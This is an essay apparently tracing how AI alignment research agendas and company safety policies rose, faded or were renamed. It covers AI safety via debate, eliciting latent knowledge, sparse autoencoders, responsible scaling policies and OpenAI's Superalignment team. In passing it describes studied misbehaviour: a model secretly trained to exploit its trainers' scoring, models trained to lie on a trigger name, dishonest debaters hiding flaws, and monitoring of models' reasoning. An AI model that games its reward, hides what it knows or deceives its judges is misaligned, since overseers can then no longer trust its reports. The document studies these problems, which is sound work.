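Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed training two copies of a system to argue against each other. A human judge asks a question, each copy answers, and the two take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which copy gave more true and useful information, and that copy wins the reward. If one copy says that a 300-page contract doesn't let a supplier raise its prices, the other can point to a clause on page 212 that does, and the judge only has to read that clause. The proposal depends on the claim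 that, when the copies are equally able, it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

They supported the claim with an argument from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads one side's argument can solve problems in the class called NP, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists, because a proposed timetable is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists think is much larger. Real debaters are not perfect, so the result shows only what debate could achieve in principle. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judging program shown six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the program was right 88.9% of the time.

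Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. A person divides a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant. If an assistant can do an hour's work, and a person can coordinate ten copies without any loss, the first round produces an assistant that can do ten hours' work and the second produces one that can do 100. The experiments covered simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, so they could not show whether questions about medicine or law can be divided this way.

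*Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. Developers train an assistant using a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. That assistant helps people judge answers to a harder task, and their judgements become the data for the next reward model. For example, someone without time to read a long book could judge a summary of it with help from assistants trained to summarize chapters.

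Ngo, in *What just happened?*, calls the three proposals "maybe-probably-equivalent" and recalls that alignment researchers discussed iterated amplification by far the most. He agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that amplification hides the hard part in how the assistants interact. He also argues that the theory had little to do with its originators' next work, which applied reinforcement learning from human feedback first in toy environments and then in language models. The case for amplification had relied on the idea that imitating people is safe, but in the papers on language models they added reinforcement learning because it improved performance.

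Research on debate itself continued but ran into trouble. In *Debate Update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. If an argument has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, yet any step the honest debater picks will almost certainly look sound. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported that people did no better on such questions when given short written debates.

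By the end of 2023 the label seemed to be falling out of use. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a supplement to that year's census, lists both debate and iterated amplification in a "Graveyard" of ideas that seemed dead. According to the supplement, "Debate is now called Critiques and ERO". Critiques are flaws that one model points out in another's answer. ERO appears to stand for externalised reasoning oversight, in which developers train a model to write out its reasoning and then check that reasoning. Iterated amplification had become critiques and recursive reward modelling. The supplement groups what remained of both ideas under scalable oversight, and describes the big laboratories as "betting the farm" on it.

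*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already used the term "scalable oversight" in 2016, two years before the three proposals. Researchers returned to this name for the problem because their names for the solutions had lost favour, not to make an old technique look new.

Debate recovered after better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to answer questions about a text they could not read. Judges who listened to two human debaters with access to the text were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

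| Study | Judge | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Program that sees six pixels | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |

In the two later studies, the debaters knew more than the judge because they had read the text, but debate is meant for debaters who are more capable than the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of advantage. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. Compared with a judge who answered alone, it helped on reading questions where the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics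 and coding. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, modelled a supervised system 400 points stronger than its supervisor on the Elo scale used in chess. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, and three other oversight games between 9% and 14%. Debate was the best of the four, but its estimated success rate was too low to rely on.

Researchers have also revised the theory in response to criticism. In the original proposal, an honest debater might need an unrealistic amount of computing power to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced this requirement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addressed obfuscated arguments by having one debater break a claim into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be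 true, so an honest debater doesn't have to find the exact flaw. The guarantee holds only if the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences between these estimates.

In the 2025 census, debate has its own heading again, with six outputs in the year to 30 November 2025. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling have no headings of their own. The 2023 and 2024 editions listed recursive reward modelling under a small heading for breaking tasks into parts, and described it as "supposedly not dead" because OpenAI planned to use it as a tool. That heading had disappeared by 2025.

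Debate's history fits the view that results mattered. Interest fell after a published problem and a negative experiment, and the critics listed in the 2023 census cited obfuscation and the failed experiments rather than the idea's age. Most of the specialists stayed. Irving worked on debate at OpenAI, and the census lists him under DeepMind in 2023 and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Better technology also helped the recovery, since nobody in 2018 had language models that could argue for several rounds. Amplification fits that view less well. It was the most discussed of the three, yet its name disappeared without a decisive test, and no one had shown that critiques or reinforcement learning from human feedback solved the same problem better.

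### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in December 2021. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and people approve its plans if the predicted picture still has a diamond in it. But a thief might put a photograph of the diamond in front of the cameras. The system would probably know this, because it had to work out what would happen in the vault to predict the picture. The problem is to train it to tell people what it knows.

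An obvious solution is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, by rewarding correct answers in cases that people can check. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One answers from the system's own information, and the other gives the answer that a person looking at the camera would believe. They disagree only when the camera fools the person, which is when people need a reporter but can't provide the right answers to train it.

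ARC worked on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce the wrong kind of reporter. One plausible situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal. The standard is much stricter than in an ordinary experiment, where a method that works 95% of the time is a success.

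In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. None of the proposals solved the problem. The contest could still be good value as a way to find promising people and ideas, but it also drew more attention to the problem than any progress on it would have. A theorist of fashion would expect that sort of attention to be short-lived.

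Late in 2022 ARC changed direction and began to publish on mechanistic anomaly detection and heuristic arguments. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to work out why a system normally predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, and to raise an alarm when it makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as a photograph in front of the lens. This requires a precise account of what it means to explain a prediction. A heuristic argument is an attempt at such an account. It is a kind of reasoning about a network that is weaker than a proof and can be revised when someone points out a fact it left out.

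The censuses show the name and the organization moving apart:

| Census | ARC's work | Other work on latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "ARC Theory": eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic arguments and anomaly detection, with no public output that year | One item in another group's list of outputs |
| 2024 | "Formalizing heuristic arguments", with 1 to 10 people and $1.7 million in announced funding | "See also" references |
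| 2025 | "Heuristic explanations", with five outputs | "Extracting latent knowledge", with nine outputs |

Work under the 2025 heading "Extracting latent knowledge" tries to decode what a model represents as true from its internal activity, even when its output is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) began this line of research with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which looked for a direction in a model's activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth should. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers when the question contained the name "Bob". Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings.

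These results are useful but address a different problem, because the researchers knew the right answers and had planted the lie themselves, whereas ARC had asked about cases that nobody can check. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also showed that methods like that of Burns and colleagues can find a different feature with the same logical pattern, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt. This is close to ARC's original worry that training might produce a reporter of what somebody believes instead of what is true.

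The name survived partly because its meaning loosened, as happened with reengineering. The phrase now covers almost any method for finding out what a model knows, and this broader work can produce papers, whereas the original version mostly produced counterexamples. Wentworth's account of selection would predict such a drift. However, his example is a newcomer who gives up on the problem, and here ARC's own specialists were the first to move on, to something more abstract and harder to publish. Their group has one to ten people and few public results, so they do not seem to have been chasing attention.

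There is still no evidence that the replacement is better. ARC gave up on simple ways of training a reporter because of the counterexamples it found, but heuristic arguments have not yet solved the diamond problem either. People in the field also still refer to the old question. The 2025 compilers describe guaranteed-safe AI, a programme that aims for mathematical guarantees about what a system does, as notable for "not requiring that we solve ELK" (eliciting latent knowledge).

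### Sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to know what each number stands for, but a single number usually responds to many unrelated things, such as Korean text, legal citations and the middle of a web address. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a combination of many numbers.

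A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small extra network that takes a list of activations, x, and turns it into a much longer list of features, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (the sum of the features)

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. A larger λ gives a shorter, more readable description that loses more of the original. Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find. Afterwards, people or other models look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

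In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split a 512-unit layer of a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, many with an obvious meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote that it was the bridge. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders.

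The method already had visible limits. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with roughly 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The 2024 census estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on sparse autoencoders and listed critics who argued, for instance, that the features depend heavily on the training data.

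In early 2025, researchers ran the decisive tests, comparing the method with much simpler ones. The usual baseline is a linear probe, a basic classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful, directly from the activations.

- Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways to detect concepts in a model and to steer its output. Prompting, which just means asking the model, was the best way to steer. Simple statistical methods were the best way to detect concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either.
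- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets and chose conditions that ought to favour sparse features, such as very little data or mislabelled examples. Autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve it.
- Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained the same autoencoder from different random starting points. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

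In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and announced that it was giving the method lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, a type absent from the training examples. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on these unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than linear probes on the unfamiliar requests. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed about half of that gap.

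Supporters did not dispute most of these numbers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied with a paper titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only what its user has thought to look for. Anthropic had some evidence that sparse autoencoders could help find unknown concepts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model that had secretly learned to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it. Three teams, whose tools included sparse autoencoders, worked out its objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Because the successful teams also searched the training data, the exercise can't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

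Anthropic kept developing related methods. In March 2025, the month of DeepMind's announcement, it published diagrams of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, built from similar sparse features. DeepMind did not abandon the method completely, and in December 2025 it released a second Gemma Scope for its newer open models.

Of the three programmes, sparse autoencoders give the clearest example of results changing minds. Critics cited measurements, and DeepMind's researchers, who had built one of the main public tools, stepped back after the negative findings. They preferred an older, simpler method that had already done better at the same task, so novelty can't explain their choice. However, the comparisons covered tasks where people already know what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders remain largely untested against similarly simple methods for discovering unknown concepts.

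The boom itself is harder to defend. Linear probes existed long before 2023, and researchers could have run the same comparisons before training autoencoders on GPT-4, but they scaled up the method first. A fair excuse is that the first autoencoders were crude, and a comparison in 2023 might have led researchers to abandon the method too early.

The paper counts do not show a decline in sparse autoencoder work following DeepMind's decision. The 2025 census lists 44 outputs under "Sparse Coding", compared with 17 examples for sparse autoencoders a year earlier. Of its 74 agenda headings, only attacks on current models had more. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 team processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server. The census year also began on 30 November 2024, almost four months before DeepMind's announcement, and many of the papers would have been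 in progress when the announcement came. Any decline might appear only in the papers of 2026.

By then there was also a new label, "pragmatic interpretability". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* defines it as applying light tools, such as probes, directly to safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering", and names Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, among its researchers. The approach had three outputs. Its tools are mostly old, so the new name resembles a consultant's rebranding, but it followed a published comparison in which the old tools had done better.

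### Counting 49 agendas across three censuses

The 2023 census has 49 separate agendas in its four subject divisions, counting activation engineering once although it appears twice. This total excludes the research organizations that the compilers grouped separately because they pursue many things at once. The table sorts the 49 by what happened to them in the next two editions. An agenda counts as having kept its label if the main words of its heading recur, and as renamed or merged if a later heading covers the same work. The rest have no heading among the active agendas in those editions.

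| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its label | 32 (65%) | 12 (24%) |
| Renamed or merged | 8 (16%) | 18 (37%) |
| No active heading | 9 (18%) | 19 (39%) |

The 12 that kept their labels until 2025 are capability evaluations, red-teaming, concept-based interpretability, causal abstractions, activation engineering, developmental interpretability, control, mild optimisation, supervising AIs improving AIs, the learning-theoretic agenda, behaviour alignment theory and natural abstractions. The renamed and merged ones are as follows, with an asterisk for doubtful matches:

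| Heading in 2023 | Heading in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Reverse engineering |
| Eliciting model anomalies | Model psychopathology |
| Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment |
| Safety scaffolds | Safeguards |
| Indirect deception monitoring | Lie and deception detectors |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Chain of thought monitoring |
| Social-instinct AGI | Brainlike-AGI safety |
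| Reward learning | Assistance games |
| ARC Theory; mechanistic anomaly detection* | Heuristic explanations |
| Anthropic and New York University's oversight work; DeepMind Scalable Alignment* | Debate |
| Open agency architecture; provably safe systems | Guaranteed-safe AI |
| OpenAI's Superalignment* | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| Understanding optimisation* | Agent foundations |
| FOCAL; Center on Long-Term Risk* | Theory for aligning multiple AIs |

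Nine agendas lost their active heading in 2024, and eight of them still had none in 2025: work on interactions between language models, Levoso's algorithm interpretability, imitation learning, detecting unfamiliar inputs, concept extrapolation, a group studying sudden jumps in capability, a formal theory of disempowerment, and performative prediction. Eleven more lost theirs in 2025: EleutherAI's interpretability work, Leap, cyborgism, task decomposition, Elicit, cognitive emulation, question-answer counterfactual intervals, causal foundations, hierarchical agency, shard theory, and boundaries.

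If all five doubtful matches are wrong, the 2025 figures become 12 kept, 13 renamed or merged and 24 missing. Either way, about three-quarters of the labels had disappeared from the headings after two years, though the work was still recognizable for between a third and a half of those.

If 19 of 49 alignment agendas disappear in two years, the yearly rate is about 22%, compared with about 0.7% for the management labels that Abrahamson and colleagues followed. The gap is much too large to take literally, because a single article was enough to keep a management label alive in their data, while an alignment agenda has to look active to reviewers who choose their own headings.

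Those choices account for some of the changes. In 2024 the compilers replaced "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment" because they wanted names that the people covered would endorse, not because researchers in the area had dropped a label. In 2025 they organized the list more by subject and less by organization. Eight of the 19 missing agendas were listed in 2023 under the name of an organization, a person or a group, so their work may continue under a broader heading. Shard theory is a better example of a label that faded, since it named an idea.

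A single year's output can make an idea look as if it has failed when it hasn't. In 2024 the compilers moved externalised reasoning oversight to a list of agendas without public output. A year later the same idea, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, had 17 outputs under the name chain of thought monitoring. The arrival of models that reason at length in writing before they answer gave researchers much more to monitor, which contributed more to the idea's later success than the new name did.

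Small agendas were no more likely to disappear than large ones. The 2023 compilers estimated that five of the 12 agendas that kept their labels had only two or three people working on them full-time. These include Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda. Their survival suggests that a label can last for years if one or two committed people keep using it, whether or not others adopt it.

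New labels can also grow quickly. "Emergent misalignment" names the finding that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. It had 17 outputs in the 2025 census, its first year, almost three times as many as debate. This is some evidence that novelty attracts work, and against Nardo's impression that new terms had stopped appearing. But the finding surprised people and other groups could reproduce it easily, either of which would attract researchers to an important result.

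The censuses are better at showing that an agenda disappeared than why. The 2023 compilers listed a postmortem as the output of only one of the 49, the group studying sudden jumps in capability. They complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed", and thought that the live agendas had changed completely in the previous five years. The censuses also contain errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company on the 2025 list, found that three of its outputs had correct links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not exist. Invented titles have little effect on a count of headings, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in the number of outputs.

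The reviewers also say that they mostly capture work that is already easy to publish. Agendas abandoned before they produced a manifesto or a paper never made the list, so the true rate of loss is probably higher.

The three programmes traced here are not a representative sample of the 49. Well-known researchers at well-funded organizations launched each of them, and each attracted enough attention for others to test it. All three still have a heading in 2025, while 19 of the 49 do not. Three agendas picked at random would all have survived about 23% of the time, but choosing programmes with long records made survival almost certain. The choice also favours the view that results matter. DeepMind had the staff to test sparse autoencoders decisively and was willing to publish a failure. Nobody did the same for concept extrapolation or cyborgism, which had an estimated four and six people in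 2023, and the censuses do not record whether they failed, ran out of money or merely lost their novelty.

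## Named safety programmes inside AI companies

Safety programmes at AI companies resemble management techniques more than research agendas do, because organizations adopt them and outsiders judge the organizations by them. A company might gain standing just by announcing one, as companies linked with total quality management did. The AI company Anthropic launched its responsible scaling policy in 2023, and the idea spread to eleven other companies. OpenAI's Superalignment team, launched the same year, lasted ten months.

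### How a responsible scaling policy works

Under a responsible scaling policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would make an AI model dangerous and which safeguards each would require. It tests its models for those abilities, and if a model reaches a threshold, the company must have the matching safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put Anthropic's models at level 2. A model would need level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need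 security that criminals were unlikely to get past. It could release the model only if experts searched thoroughly for catastrophic uses and found none.

Abilities can grow between tests, so Anthropic planned to test again whenever effective computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It also aimed for tests that would give a warning at no more than one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. Under this plan, if a model passed at 100 units, Anthropic would test it again at 400, and the model would not become dangerous before 600.

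Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy and urged every leading developer to adopt a similar one.

### Twelve companies, twelve names

The idea came from outside the companies. Anthropic credited Paul Christiano, who had worked on amplification and eliciting latent knowledge, and ARC Evals, the model-testing group at his Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals later became METR, an independent non-profit. METR catalogues the policies, drafts examples and offers to help companies write their own, which makes it the nearest equivalent to a fashion setter. Unlike a consultancy, it doesn't need a new product to sell when interest in the policies fades.

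| Date | Event | Companies with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 3 |
| March 2025 | METR counts the published policies | 12 |
| December 2025 | METR counts them again | 12 |

The jump followed the UK Government's announcement in May 2024 that 16 companies at the AI Seoul Summit had agreed to safety commitments. These included not developing or deploying a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, and publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the 20 signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, have published no framework. IBM only summarized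 its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. That is plausible, but METR's predecessor was already promoting the idea and governments were drafting similar proposals, so the companies may all have been responding to the same pressure. The Seoul deadline explains later adoptions better than imitation alone.

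Companies gave similar policies different names, such as Magic's AGI Readiness Policy, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Reengineering was the reverse, as consultants sold many different things under that one name. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the 12 policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for halting development. Six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, contain all nine. The thresholds can also be similar. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's first threshold for weapons concerned a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI's concerned a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

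Some differences in content affect which models cross a company's threshold. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, whereas OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of tools available in 2021. If a rival had already released a model that could help novices make a pathogen, an equally capable new model could still cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Meta's.

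AI companies' safety frameworks can have similar names but differ in substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework scored 24% and Naver's AI Safety Framework scored 10%. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, so that comparison needs some caution. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%, and a framework combining the best answer to each criterion would have scored 51%.

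The first three companies to adopt a policy averaged 29%, and the other nine averaged 16%. Late adopters may have done the minimum to keep their promise. But the first three also build some of the most capable models, so they have more reason to plan for dangerous ones.

The separate names look mostly like an attempt by companies to distinguish themselves. A company can do what its rivals do while appearing to have its own approach, which combines the two tendencies Simmel saw in fashion, imitation and differentiation. But a name is easy to choose, and companies usually name their own policies, so the choice is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

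### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still began by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that wording in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections as its own commitment and moved stronger security, meant to stop theft by well-resourced states, to the recommendations. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models.

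Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. It makes no such promise if a rival with weak safeguards is ahead or close behind. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

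Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also described what it had learned from using the policy:

- Thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high.
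- A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

The best evidence that Anthropic changed its policy because of results is that the thresholds proved ambiguous, which it could hardly have known without running the tests. The collective action argument is less convincing as a lesson, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. In the original policy, it refused to count other companies' models when measuring the danger from its own, specifically to avoid a race to the bottom. By 2026 the expensive safeguards were closer to being required. A company that had gained reputation from a promise that initially required little would have had reason to drop it then,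 but so would one that had underestimated the cost.

The promise had also been weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the first version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover cases where a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. That year it also replaced the sixfold safety buffer with informal estimates, explaining that the science of testing could not support a precise figure. In May 2025, the month it first put level 3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that theft by a few employees would add little to the main danger, which came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards.

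Other companies had loosened their policies before Anthropic's rewrite. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had removed a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, and that Google DeepMind had begun to let itself justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with competitors'. They saw no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic published extensive reasons for its own.

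Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some people had also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding. The new reports don't fully make up for this, since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

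They became more positive about the change after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company a reason to play down the risk of its models. They preferred an openly explained change to either. Their argument depends on Anthropic being right that a pause would have achieved little. They also acknowledge that a pause could have been a credible warning and moved others to act, which a report saying the risk is high would be less likely to do.

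Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, so the name has outlasted what the company once considered the policy's most notable feature.

### What the law now requires

Laws could keep the practice going even if companies stop using their labels. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine would be small for Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round.

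The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. The framework's risk levels must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

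Earlier management fashions became institutions when people won political support for them and turned them into standards. Safety frameworks are now gaining both through legislation and the European code. The California law leaves much of a framework's content to the developer but penalizes a company for breaking its own promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The European code makes this harder by requiring measurable risk levels. Stelling and colleagues found that every company they assessed scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

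In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory obligations. It could retire the Responsible Scaling Policy name and still be legally required to keep a framework. That requirement might also preserve paperwork that does little for safety, just as companies can hold ISO 9000 certificates without much improvement in quality.

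### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would try to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike. They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to do much of the alignment work. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

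The wording left room for disagreement. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and another 200 over the next four years, the promise would cover 20 of the 300 units, or less than 7%. A reader who remembered only "20% of computing power" would expect 60 units.

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of the much more capable GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, though generally not as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. This was an early result on the team's central question of whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system.

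Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help achieve its safety goals. Leike, however, wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received its promised share of computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

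Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. He had been on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and he lost his seat when Altman returned, so he may have left for reasons unrelated to the research. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue similar work.

### The five observations applied to both

| Observation | Anthropic's promise to pause | Superalignment team |
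|---|---|---|
| Did the end follow negative findings? | Partly: tests could not settle whether models had crossed thresholds | No |
| What do critics cite? | Loss of trust and reliance on self-reporting | Lack of computing power and low priority |
| Who left first? | xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their policies earlier | The team's two leaders |
| Does the content survive? | As industry recommendations, and as a promise to delay in two situations | Yes, as weak-to-strong research and at Anthropic |
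| Did anyone show that the successor was better? | No | No |

Novelty does not explain either ending well. Nobody complained that the promise to pause was out of date, and Anthropic replaced it with something less demanding rather than more exciting. Competition and cost seem to have mattered most, along with what the company learned about its tests. If companies drop the promise mainly because of competition, we would expect them to restore it once rivals accept the same limits. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development make it possible to test this.

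After leaving the Superalignment team, Leike continued the same kind of work for another employer, so he seems to have lost confidence in OpenAI rather than in the research. The departure of specialists is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the idea had failed. Weak-to-strong generalization also had its own heading in the 2025 census of alignment agendas. The closest parallel is the British quality circles that ended because senior managers did not support them.

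OpenAI in effect claimed that it absorbed the team's work into the rest of the company. Records could support this claim if they showed as many people and as much computing power on the problem a year later as before. Outsiders can't tell whether a group's work continued just from a company's statement that it is integrating the group.

### What the companies' documents cannot show

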